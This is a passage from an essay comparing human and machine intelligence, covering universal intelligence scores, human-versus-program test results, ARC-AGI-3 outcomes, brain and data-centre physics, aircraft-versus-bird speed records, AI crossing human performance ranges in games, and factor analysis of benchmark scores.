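Armstrong's example makes it plausible that people lack AIXI's breadth, but it doesn't establish that their score is low. The example involves a complicated environment, and such environments have tiny weights. An agent's score depends mostly on simple environments, where Legg and Hutter expected people to do well. The score also depends on the choice of reference machine. A programming language in which everyday situations have short descriptions would raise the human score.

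A commenter on the post objected that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines. For example, AIXI would learn to predict the output of an unbroken cipher after a few thousand mistakes, but no feasible computer could. So no machine will ever close the whole gap between people and AIXI. To find out how far machines could surpass people, one would have to compare people with the best program a real computer can run.

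Armstrong also doubted that generality is worth its cost. In a toy model, an intelligence has three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each on a scale from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three. This rule punishes any serious weakness, so it seems to favour generalists. But suppose that the first three designs below take the same effort to build:

| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
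|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| 21, 21, 5 (two specialists joined in one brain) | 2,205 |

The extreme specialist wins. The last row assumes that abilities interfere with each other, so combining a social specialist (100, 5, 5) with a spatial one (5, 100, 5) produces something weaker than either. Armstrong chose these numbers to show that such a world is possible. He had no evidence that our world is like this, and he was still convinced that general intelligence can exist.

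The best evidence against the model is the range of work people do. Wei Dai, another contributor, asked why evolution had not filled the world's niches with specialised intelligent species if specialists are so much easier to make. One species learned chemical engineering, programming and hundreds of other trades that evolution never prepared it for. Armstrong accepted that people are extremely successful but thought that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way", especially when each generation builds on the last. If so, people could have a low score and still dominate the planet. That would not settle whether a machine with a higher score would gain much from it. One contributor replied that returns to intelligence don't seem to diminish much up to the mathematician John von Neumann, but that evidence covers only humans.

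### Whether people can learn anything at all

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether human intelligence is *universal*, meaning able to keep improving itself without limit. A learner that is universal in this sense need not have a high universal intelligence score, because it could be so slow that it would do badly in almost any test of fixed length.

Hall takes the case against universality seriously. Animals learn, but each species can learn only so much, and people settle into a stable understanding of the world after childhood. Early programs that tried to improve themselves eventually stopped making progress. Any fast learner also needs a strong *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some explanations over others, and a stronger bias narrows the range of things the learner can learn.

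Hall points out that Solomonoff's theory contains no point at which approximations have to stop improving. Hall also thinks that something qualitative must separate people from Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger but whose technology barely changed for 100,000 years. The Neanderthal comparison is weak evidence, because researchers still dispute why the Neanderthals disappeared.

Hall finds the argument from science as a whole most compelling. An individual scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and may cling to the wrong assumptions for a whole career. A scientific community can try many people's assumptions until one fits, and it has no obvious upper limit. Hall concludes that the scientific community is an example of universality, although the average individual may fall just short. If Hall is right, machines will be faster and have more capacity than people, but people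 could eventually learn anything that machines can understand.

Two of the best-known figures in AI disagreed about the same question in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called human generality an illusion. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they cannot hold enough moves in memory. In an excerpt quoted by Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), he said that people are general only across the problems they can imagine.

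Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but Hassabis argued that brains are approximately Turing machines and could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

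LeCun replied in a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They grant that brains are approximately Turing machines but argue that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

A small calculation supports them. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but at one step per second without sleep, 80 years is enough for only about 2.5 billion steps. A computer running a billion steps per second finishes that many in two and a half seconds. Hassabis is right about what people could learn in principle, but the universal intelligence score depends on what an agent achieves while rewards are still available. His argument about inventing chess is better because it concerns something people have actually done.

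LeCun has also described a task that people could not learn, which Yampolskiy (2021) quotes in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and the visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. LeCun is sure that if a device scrambled the fibres in a fixed random order, even someone who had lived with it since infancy would never see as well as other people.

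Scrambling the fibres would barely affect Solomonoff's predictor. Specifying a random order for a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits, so the scrambling raises the limit on the predictor's mistakes by about that number. That is about as many mistakes as getting every fibre wrong in 19 snapshots from one eye. Nobody has carried out LeCun's experiment on a person, but the example illustrates how much faster than people the ideal could learn in an unfamiliar world.

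People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet on a 1996 study in which people had to find the *longest* route instead. They did worse than a program that simply went to the farthest remaining point each time. Replacing "shortest" with "longest" hardly changes the length of the program that describes the task, so an agent close to AIXI should handle both tasks, whereas people evidently have a specific skill for finding short routes.

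### People and a simple program take the same test

Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than simple learning algorithms. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) describes an attempt to find out, using a test derived from universal intelligence. The player moves among three to nine cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns and leave positive and negative rewards in the cells they visit. The player sees everything but must work out which character is which and where each will go next. A complete test has seven rounds of 20 to 80 moves, 350 in total. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and random play earns 0 on average.

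Twenty people from a university department took the test, and so did a program that used *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. It adjusts an entry slightly whenever the action leads to a reward. Q-learning resembles the crude learner that ranks above Deep Blue by Legg and Hutter's reasoning.

The people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.51). With only 20 pairs of tests, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.09 in the program's favour to about 0.05 in the people's favour. Both did worse when the characters followed more complex patterns, and the program's results depended more strongly on complexity.

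Insa-Cabrera and colleagues helped the program by choosing its settings after trying 400 combinations on similar games. But people could carry lessons from one round to the next, while the program started afresh each time. The test also left out much of the original theory. For instance, Good and Evil never reacted to the player. There was also no perfect player for comparison, so we can't tell from the results how far the people or the program were from the best possible score.

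Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that the test was at fault, rather than concluding that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They do not consider Q-learning very intelligent. A universal distribution gives most of its weight to simple patterns, which leaves little room for rich interaction. They wanted environments that reward social skills and the gradual accumulation of knowledge. The Anytime Universal Intelligence project, which they were part of, later proposed a more realistic "Darwin-Wallace" distribution of environments.

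If we accept the original test, people score about the same as this version of Q-learning, a program that does little more than fill in a table. It is easy to write a better learner, so this would leave enormous room for scores above people's. But people have built cities and sent spacecraft to other planets, so the scale would be missing most of what makes them successful. Much of that success comes from language, teaching and tools, which help only in a world that contains other people and their work. The universal intelligence score includes such worlds, but they take so many bits to describe that they barely affect the result.

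### Everyday predictions and next words

People do much better when a test draws on everyday life. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had about 350 undergraduates make predictions from a single number. For example, a student might predict how long a man who is now 60 will live, or how long a poem is if someone quotes its fifth line. The psychologists compared the answers with the best possible guesses, calculated from real data on lifespans, poems, film earnings and other everyday quantities.

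The best guess depends on how the quantity is distributed. If T is the total and t is the number given, and t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T, then Bayes' rule gives:

```
p(T | t)  ∝  p(T) / T     for T ≥ t
```

The best guess is the median of this distribution, the value T is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Lifespans cluster around an average, so a good guess for a young man is close to that average, and for a very old man it is a few years more than his present age. Poem lengths have no typical value, since most poems are short and a few are enormous. If p(T) is proportional to 1/T, the best guess is always twice the number given, so a listener should guess 10 lines after hearing line 5 and 100 after hearing line 50.

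The students' typical answers followed the right pattern for most of the quantities, but they overestimated the reigns of the pharaohs, which few of them can have known much about. However, this result applies to the group's middle answer. Michael Mozer and colleagues showed in 2008 that a group's answers can look nearly optimal even if each member remembers only a couple of examples, so individuals may be much further from the best guess than the group is.

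Even so, the study shows that there is little room to do better than people on some questions. With the same experience and only the same single number, AIXI could not do much better than the best guess. A person who knows roughly how long people live has already used most of the available information.

People are much further from the ideal at next-word prediction. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had about 60 people guess the next token of texts from the internet. The people were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was right 49% of the time. A second experiment measured how much probability people gave to the correct token, and they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. The participants had little practice, since people don't normally guess fragments of words. But the gap is large, and language models have improved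 greatly since then.

Of all the comparisons between people and machines, text prediction is the closest to what Solomonoff's predictor does. It supports the view that people are well below the ideal and that machines have passed them. But a system can have a large advantage on something close to the theory's own measure and still be much less useful than a person. GPT-3 was already better than people at predicting text, yet it could not have done most office jobs.

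### Learning from few examples

AIXI's advantage is that it needs less experience than any other agent, averaged over all computable environments. It is therefore better to compare people and machines by how much experience they need than by how much they know.

People seem to be far ahead of language models at learning language from limited text. A child hears roughly 100 million words by early adolescence, while the text collections that Genewein and colleagues mention run to three trillion tokens, about 30,000 times as much. Children also see, touch and ask questions, and their brains come with whatever evolution has built in. But the human genome is too small to hold the missing text in another form. Its three billion letters, at two bits each, come to less than a gigabyte, while three trillion tokens take up several terabytes. People more likely inherit an efficient way of learning.

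Machines have recently overtaken people at learning unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation tests this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games in a series that Chollet started. *Schema* (2026) describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid, where the player has to discover the rules and goals. Each game has several levels, which combine the rules in increasingly difficult ways. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions this takes compared with people new to the game. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a player who needs twice as many actions as those people gets about a quarter of the credit.

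When the test came out in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100% and the best AI 0.26%. The 100% means that each game was beaten by at least two people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and had one attempt at each game. In the 25 games with published results, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Only two of the 14 people who tried the hardest game beat it, while all ten who tried the easiest did.

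By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had practically solved the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores on 55 games that the foundation keeps private. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. This harness lets the model keep only its own written notes between steps. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

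*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the software around the model. That software does affect scores, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two changes tripled those of an earlier model. But people remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a comparison with them should let the model do so too. The model may still have an advantage, because its stored reasoning works partly like a notepad, which the participants did not have.

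Later results make the trend fairly clear. TecStudio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Astra's successor was the first model to reach a perfect score on the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) adds that it did so with the more generous harness, and that a small team, Tufa Labs, won a separate competition with 72.56%, using a program anyone can download and run offline.

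If anything, these games favour people, because ARC Prize removed or revised any that too few people could solve, and the games require only basic ideas about objects and space. A machine has now learned them from less experience than people need. But the games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

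The two comparisons have different winners because their starting points differ. Astra needs fewer actions than a person once the game begins, but it had already trained on a vast amount of data. A fair comparison with AIXI has to include that training, and by that measure a child who learns to talk from 100 million words may still be closer to the ideal than the most capable language model. Machines can surpass people at a task without getting closer to AIXI in this respect, because they can make up for inefficient learning with more data.

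### The physical room above people

The physical argument that intelligence can exceed the human level does not depend on a universal score. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg compares a brain with a large data centre. The ratios in the last column are derived from his figures.

| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
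| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about a million |
| Signal frequency | 100–200 per second | 10 billion per second | 50–100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

A nerve signal travelling at about 30 metres per second takes about five milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in the same time, so a machine the size of a country could coordinate its parts as quickly as a brain does. Legg concludes that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit, just as human muscles do not limit how much a crane can lift.

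Copying may matter more than speed. It takes more than twenty years to train a surgeon, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A fast network connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer a 140-gigabyte model the size of Chinchilla, with everything it has learned, in about two minutes. Genewein and colleagues add that identical systems can also pool what they learn from separate experiences, while people have to share their knowledge through speech and writing, which are slow. As a possible drawback, they mention the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that this limit forces people to form deep, compact ideas about the world, and that machines with faster connections might never need to.

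Legg's figures show that machines can be far bigger and faster than brains, but not how much smarter this makes them. Brute-force versions of AIXI gain very little from faster computers. Methods that learn from data gain much more, but only experiments can show how much more.

Some people argue that the brain is already close to the best possible design for its energy use. It has roughly 10^14 connections, each carrying about one signal per second, and uses about 10 watts to do this, or about 10^(−13) joules per signal. They say most of that energy goes into moving signals through about a millimetre of wiring, and that ordinary computer chips need at least as much to send a bit that far. On this view, a machine would have trouble getting much more thinking out of 10 watts with any conventional technology, even though each signal in the brain uses some 30 million times the theoretical minimum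 energy for erasing one bit at body temperature.

ARC Prize's figures suggest that machines are still much less economical than people. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 per game before bonuses. The energy a participant's brain used on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, but that figure is not directly comparable to Astra's price, which also covers hardware and profit.

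But the energy argument implies a limit only on intelligence per watt, and a machine doesn't have to run on 10 watts. A 200-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains. Efficient wiring also doesn't imply that the brain learns in the best possible way. No chimpanzee has learned algebra, even though chimpanzees have much the same kind of nerve cells as people and should therefore have brains about as efficient by this measure.

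More speed would also help with some problems more than others. Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times faster on hardware of the same cost, fast enough to take a college course in ten minutes. Mathematics could advance at that pace, but cells and crops would still grow at their usual speed. For a mind running a thousand times faster than a person's, a week-long laboratory experiment would take the equivalent of 19 years.

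## Aircraft passing birds and machines passing people

People who expect machines to surpass human intelligence often compare them to vehicles. *Human-level is not the limit*, a short introduction to the subject, points out that airplanes are much faster than people and bulldozers much stronger. It suggests that machines can similarly become much better than people at solving problems in general.

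A bird's speed depends on what its muscles can deliver, how much food it can find and whether it can still land on a branch. No law of physics singles out that speed, so flying machines had no reason to settle at it. Human intelligence also reflects the limits of a particular animal. *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls the human level "not a natural plateau" and mentions the slow firing of nerve cells and the size of skull that fits through the birth canal. Machines have neither limit, so on this argument their intelligence need not settle at the human level.

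The argument removes one reason to expect AI to stop at human level. Supporting the convergence claim also requires a reason to expect progress towards an ultimate limit. Vehicles are a test case for this because speed also has an ultimate limit, the speed of light, which can be defined without choosing a reference machine.

### Seventy years of speed records

The Wright brothers estimated that their Flyer flew through the air at 50 km/h on December 17, 1903, though a strong headwind held its ground speed to 11 km/h. Most birds cruise at between 30 and 80 km/h, so the first powered airplane already flew about as fast as an ordinary bird, and later airplanes soon overtook the faster birds.

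| Speed to beat | First airspeed record clearly above it |
|---|---|
| Most birds when cruising: up to about 80 km/h | 107 km/h, July 1910 |
| Common swift in level flight: about 112 km/h | 120 km/h, May 1911 |
| Fastest known dive of a peregrine falcon: about 389 km/h | 417 km/h, November 1923 |
| Light: about 1.08 billion km/h | None |

Aircraft speed records did not plateau at any of the birds' speeds. Using a falcon's dive as the standard also favors the bird, since the airplane that exceeded that speed in 1923 was flying level.

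Progress was uneven, though. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, calculated the rates in *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. Up to 1955 the record rose by an average of 26 km/h a year. In March 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it by about 500 km/h in one flight, a gain that would have taken 19 years at the old rate. Counting that jump, the record rose by about 208 km/h a year until 1965. Over the next eleven years it rose by only 198 km/h in total. The Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird set the present record for a crewed jet, 3,530 km/h, in July 1976, and it has now stood for fifty years.

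The Blackbird flew about 30 times as fast as a swift and about nine times as fast as a diving peregrine, but light is about 300,000 times as fast as the Blackbird. Aircraft did converge on the speed of light in one sense, since every new record reduced the gap, but all the records from 1903 to 1976 closed only about 0.0003% of it. Even at the pace of the best decade, closing the rest would take about five million years. The Space Shuttle reached 28,000 km/h on re-entry in 1981, less than 1/38,000 of the speed of light.

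A limit can therefore exist, and progress can go far beyond anything in nature, yet stop for reasons unrelated to that limit. For aircraft, economics mattered more. The energy needed to overcome air resistance over a given distance rises roughly with the square of the speed, and fast aircraft are also noisy and expensive to maintain. Concorde carried passengers at about 2,000 km/h until 2003. Airliners today cruise at about 900 km/h, which is much faster than any bird but much slower than the planes engineers knew how to build in the 1950s.

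AI could level off in the same way, when further improvement costs more than customers will pay. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, as the airspeed records do. But they also distinguish computing from flight, estimating that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If this continued for ten years, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000. Fuel has never become cheaper at anything like that rate. Falling costs should keep raising the level at which AI becomes too expensive to improve, unless each further gain in ability requires enough extra computation to cancel the savings.

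### When one method runs out

The speed records also show that progress can stall with one technology and continue with others. In April 1939 a German piston-engined airplane reached 755 km/h. The best officially listed speed for such an airplane in level flight was 855 km/h in 2017, an improvement of 13% in 78 years. Propellers work badly as their tips approach the speed of sound. The overall record kept rising because jets and rockets took over.

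Cars had a similar history. AI Impacts (2019) found that the land speed record was rising by only about 3 km/h a year before jet-propelled cars took over in 1964. It then rose by about 264 km/h a year until 1965. A forecaster in 1962 who looked only at cars with driven wheels could reasonably have concluded that land speed was close to its limit. That would have been right for cars with driven wheels, whose record is now 745 km/h, but a jet car reached 1,228 km/h in 1997, which is still the overall record.

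So a plateau in one kind of AI would be weak evidence of a limit on AI in general. But a better method may not follow one that has stopped improving, as with crewed jets, whose airspeed record has stood for half a century.

We also don't know how far above us the limits on intelligence are. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) accepts that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to a limit, but sees no more reason to think the limits must be far away. It suggests that some limits might come from complexity rather than a simple physical law. Its example is Dunbar's number, a correlation between brain size and group size in primates that suggests people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. The example is not very convincing for machines, since a limit derived from primate brains need not apply to anything else. The general point is stronger, because nobody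 can calculate how far a person's universal intelligence score is from AIXI's, whereas physicists could compare a bird's speed with the speed of light before anyone built an airplane.

### Why aircraft did not need to be good birds

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo instead uses the comparison to ask whether the brain's complexity is a reason to expect slow progress in AI. He imagines the equivalent argument in the late 1800s. An optimist expects flying machines soon after engines become as powerful for their weight as bird muscle. A sceptic replies that nobody understands how birds steer or soar without flapping, and that evolution needed countless generations to produce them.

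To see who would have been right, Kokotajlo had an assistant collect figures on historical engines. Power per kilogram rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane but not in which decade. A strong engine can't make a bad design work, and he says Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with a hundred times the power. But more power makes it easier to find a design that works. He thinks larger networks and longer training do the same for AI.

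He argues that evolution would have made brains intricate and efficient even if a simple design ten times as large could do the same work, because a brain that size would use too much energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal. Listing the brain's remarkable features therefore provides almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. A critic has to show both that a particular feature is necessary and that developers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have enough computing power.

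Kokotajlo calls the history of flight weak evidence, and it is only one case. The data were incomplete, and many figures for steam engines used the weight of the entire locomotive. He wanted someone to study other inventions with an obvious counterpart in nature, to see whether flight was typical.

His explanation does fit another record. The fastest human-powered aircraft, Musculair 2, reached 44 km/h in 1985, so even after eighty years of progress in aerodynamics, it was no faster than many birds. Power does not fully explain speed, since a glider averaged 307 km/h over more than 500 km in 2006 by using moving air. But much of the advantage of aircraft over birds came from using more energy. The comparison between a 20-watt brain and a 200-megawatt data centre suggests that much of AI's advantage over people could also come from using more energy.

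The aircraft analogy supports the prediction that machines will pass people, but it fits less well with the prediction that they will approach AIXI. Kokotajlo's main example is data efficiency. People learn from far less experience than AI systems do, and he replies that airplanes work fine even though a bird as wasteful would soon starve. But data efficiency is AIXI's strength, so developers who make up for poor efficiency with more data have less reason to move their systems towards AIXI.

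Kokotajlo also sketches a better version of the objection, in which data efficiency is necessary. Work such as running a company or designing new chips offers little data and makes mistakes expensive, so a slow learner might never become good at it. He was not persuaded, and GPT-6 Astra gives him some support, because after enormous training it learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly.

### What planes still cannot do

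Aircraft transformed war and travel without acquiring many of the abilities of birds. No airplane can seize a goat and drop it off a cliff, as some eagles do, or repair its own wings. A hummingbird can hold its position in gusts that would wreck a machine. Some sceptics find something AI cannot do and infer that it will not change much. A satirist could use the same reasoning to conclude that people have built only narrow flying machines, that "general flight" is decades away and that pigeons and hawks can feel secure in their jobs. Pigeons did lose the job of carrying messages, mainly to the telegraph and radio, which do not fly.

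The same facts count against the idea that designs converge on one ideal. Aircraft improved for more than a century, but they became more varied instead of turning into a single machine that does everything a bird does, only better. The Blackbird could not hover like a helicopter, but it flew almost nine times as fast as the fastest helicopter, which reached 401 km/h in 1986. Designs for different purposes diverged because features that help with one job get in the way of another.

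George (2019), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, worries that engineers who aim at a score may build something that scores well but lacks the ability they wanted. A flight researcher who ignores birds, he writes, "defines an objective function for flight and ends up creating a catapult." A catapult can throw a stone faster than most birds fly, so it would do well on a test of speed or distance, but the stone cannot steer, stay in the air or control its landing. George thought the successes of deep learning at the time differed from human intelligence in a similar way, and wanted researchers to study the differences.

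AI systems are much broader now than in 2019, so they are harder to dismiss as catapults, but his warning about scores still applies. A test of everything people value about flight would have to include steering and landing, and someone would have to decide how much each should count. Measuring speed requires no such weighting, although speed records still need rules about dives, wind and whether a pilot is on board. If intelligence consists of several abilities that do not rise together, comparing the speed of aircraft and birds is a poor model for comparing the intelligence of machines and people.

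In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), the writer Venkatesh Rao rejects the idea of progress towards general intelligence, comparing it to the belief that better and better airplanes will "converge to a time machine or hyperspace drive". He thinks the word "general" hides a gap in the argument. A universal Turing machine is general in a precise sense, because it can run any program, but it does not follow that intelligence can be general in a comparable way. He doesn't consider people general intelligences either.

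Rao's comparison is too strong in one respect. Any program that can act in computable environments has a universal intelligence score, and a better program can have a higher one, whereas better airplanes are no closer to being time machines. Legg and Hutter supplied the definition of generality that Rao finds missing. His objection to the word "converge" is stronger. Engineers who wanted to carry people and bombs faster built airplanes that did so, but improving those airplanes would not have produced a hyperspace drive. Similarly, developers who improve AI at the work their customers want may get systems that do that work better without converging on one ideal of intelligence.

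### How long machines took to pass people at single tasks

Comparisons with vehicles are only indirect evidence about AI. Games and other tests provide direct evidence, because people and programs have taken part in the same ones for decades. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) belongs to a series that estimates when programs reached the level of a human beginner and when they matched or passed the best people. Its figures for five tasks are:

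| Task | First program to beginner level | Beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years (1956–1994) |
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987–2017) |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years |
| Image classification | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) |

Chess has the best scale. Players' Elo ratings predict results through this formula, where a draw counts as half a point:

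```
expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))
```

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent gets. AI Impacts put a beginner at 800, a level that a program had apparently reached by 1957. That date comes from a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. AI Impacts used 2006 as the date when programs reached the top of the human range, because the program Rybka was then rated 2902 and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not show which player is stronger overall.

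From these figures, programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, so programs gained about 47 points a year after passing people. The formula predicts that a player with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, the highest ever for a human, would score about two points in a hundred games against that program. Computer ratings come mostly from games between computers, so they do not match human ratings exactly, and the 1957 figure is uncertain. Still, there is no sign that programs slowed down when they reached the level of the best people, which is much better evidence against a barrier at human level than any comparison between aircraft and birds.

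The dates for the other tasks depend on rougher definitions:

- **Go.** The lowest human rank is 30 kyu, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses that programs had passed beginners by 1987. She dates superhuman play to 2017. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match that May, and by October a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the one that had done so.
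- **Draughts.** AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* takes a television demonstration of Arthur Samuel's program in 1956 as weak evidence of beginner level. The end date is a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer. Chinook never actually beat him.
- **StarCraft.** The end point in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) is the level of a strong professional, which is a lower standard than beating everyone.
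- **Image classification.** In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the "beginners" were five people without training, who had five guesses per picture and got a median of 81% right. The "expert" was one trained person with an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 pictures. A program reached 4.5% in 2015. With a sample of that size, the person's true error rate could easily have been 4.5% too, so the exact year means little.

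The times vary so much that they hardly support a general forecast. *Plenty of Room Above Us* holds that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny next to the difference between the idiot and a mouse. If so, one might expect machines to take a long time to match the least able people and then to pass the most able almost at once. Image classification roughly followed this pattern, but chess did not. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) suggests this may be because the worst human chess players play about as badly as anyone can. The first complete chess program apparently already played at beginner level, which fits that explanation. Almost everyone can recognise a dog without effort, so even untrained people set a high standard in image classification, while chess beginners have no comparable head start.

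AI can also take years to close a gap with people that looks small. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, by examining images of the back of the eye. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, automated systems started just below the level of human experts and took about ten years to reach it. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, AI went from almost complete failure to surpassing typical successful players in about six months.

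Machines mastered all of these tasks, and each has a clear way of keeping score. Because the list includes only mastered tasks, it cannot include one at which AI got stuck just below human level. The list shows that human level is not a barrier in general, but it does not show that every ability will follow the same course.

### Perfect play in draughts

Draughts is the only game in the table in which programs reached perfect play. In 2007, 13 years after Chinook's match with Tinsley, Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that each side can force a draw from the starting position, and worked out how. In one sense, programs had very little room to improve on the best human, since even a perfect player can be sure only of a draw against him.

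Even in draughts, a small game whose best guaranteed result is known, perfect programs need not play alike. One might set traps while another steers towards quick draws. As AI Impacts points out, a program that never loses could still get better at beating weaker opponents.

The separate records also don't suggest convergence on one design. Chinook could not play chess, and Rybka could not play Go. The best evidence for convergence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AI Impacts puts its chess rating at just under 3500, close to the best specialised programs of 2020, so its more general learning method made it little or no weaker. But AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game and was given the rules.

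## Whether deployed systems become general and alike

AlphaZero learned three games with one method but needed a separate network for each. A current language model writes code, answers legal questions and proves theorems with a single network. If the abilities of such systems rise together, that would fit the view that AI is advancing along one scale with AIXI at the top. Growing similarity between different companies' systems would also give that view some support. But either trend could occur without the other, since one company could build a model that is good at everything but works differently from all others, and many companies could build nearly identical specialized models.

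### How factor analysis works

To explain why people's scores on different mental tests rise together, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single quantity, *g*, contributes to all of them:

```
score on a test  =  loading · g  +  a part specific to that test
```

To estimate the loadings, researchers first rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread. A test's loading is then its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

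Suppose many models take tests in mathematics, coding and law. In this made-up example, the correlation is 0.72 between mathematics and coding, 0.63 between mathematics and law, and 0.56 between coding and law. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for law reproduce all three. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that g accounts for, which is 81% for mathematics, 64% for coding and 49% for law, or about 65% on average. Three loadings can usually reproduce three correlations, so this example is a weak test of the theory. Twelve tests have 66 correlations, and it would be remarkable if twelve loadings reproduced them all.

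A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. It gives higher percentages because it also includes some of the variation specific to single tests. In the example, its first component would capture about 76% of the variation.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

Researchers can apply these methods to AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the mental tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, did this early on and found a strong general factor. Models with more parameters scored higher on it, with diminishing returns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one across ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed models released up to the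 end of 2025, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, perhaps because its tests are more varied and include questions about videos and the factory-building game Factorio.

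| Study | Data | Variation captured by the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 tests | 79.4% |
| Epoch AI | Tests created since 2023, models with at least 8 scores | about half |

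The percentages are only roughly comparable, since the first two come from factor analysis and the others from principal components. Krakauer notes that for people, the first component typically captures 40–60% of the variance. AI models' scores therefore correlate with one another about as strongly as people's do, and probably more strongly.

Epoch AI uses this regularity to combine 39 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which Epoch estimates together from all the available scores. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

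```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))
```

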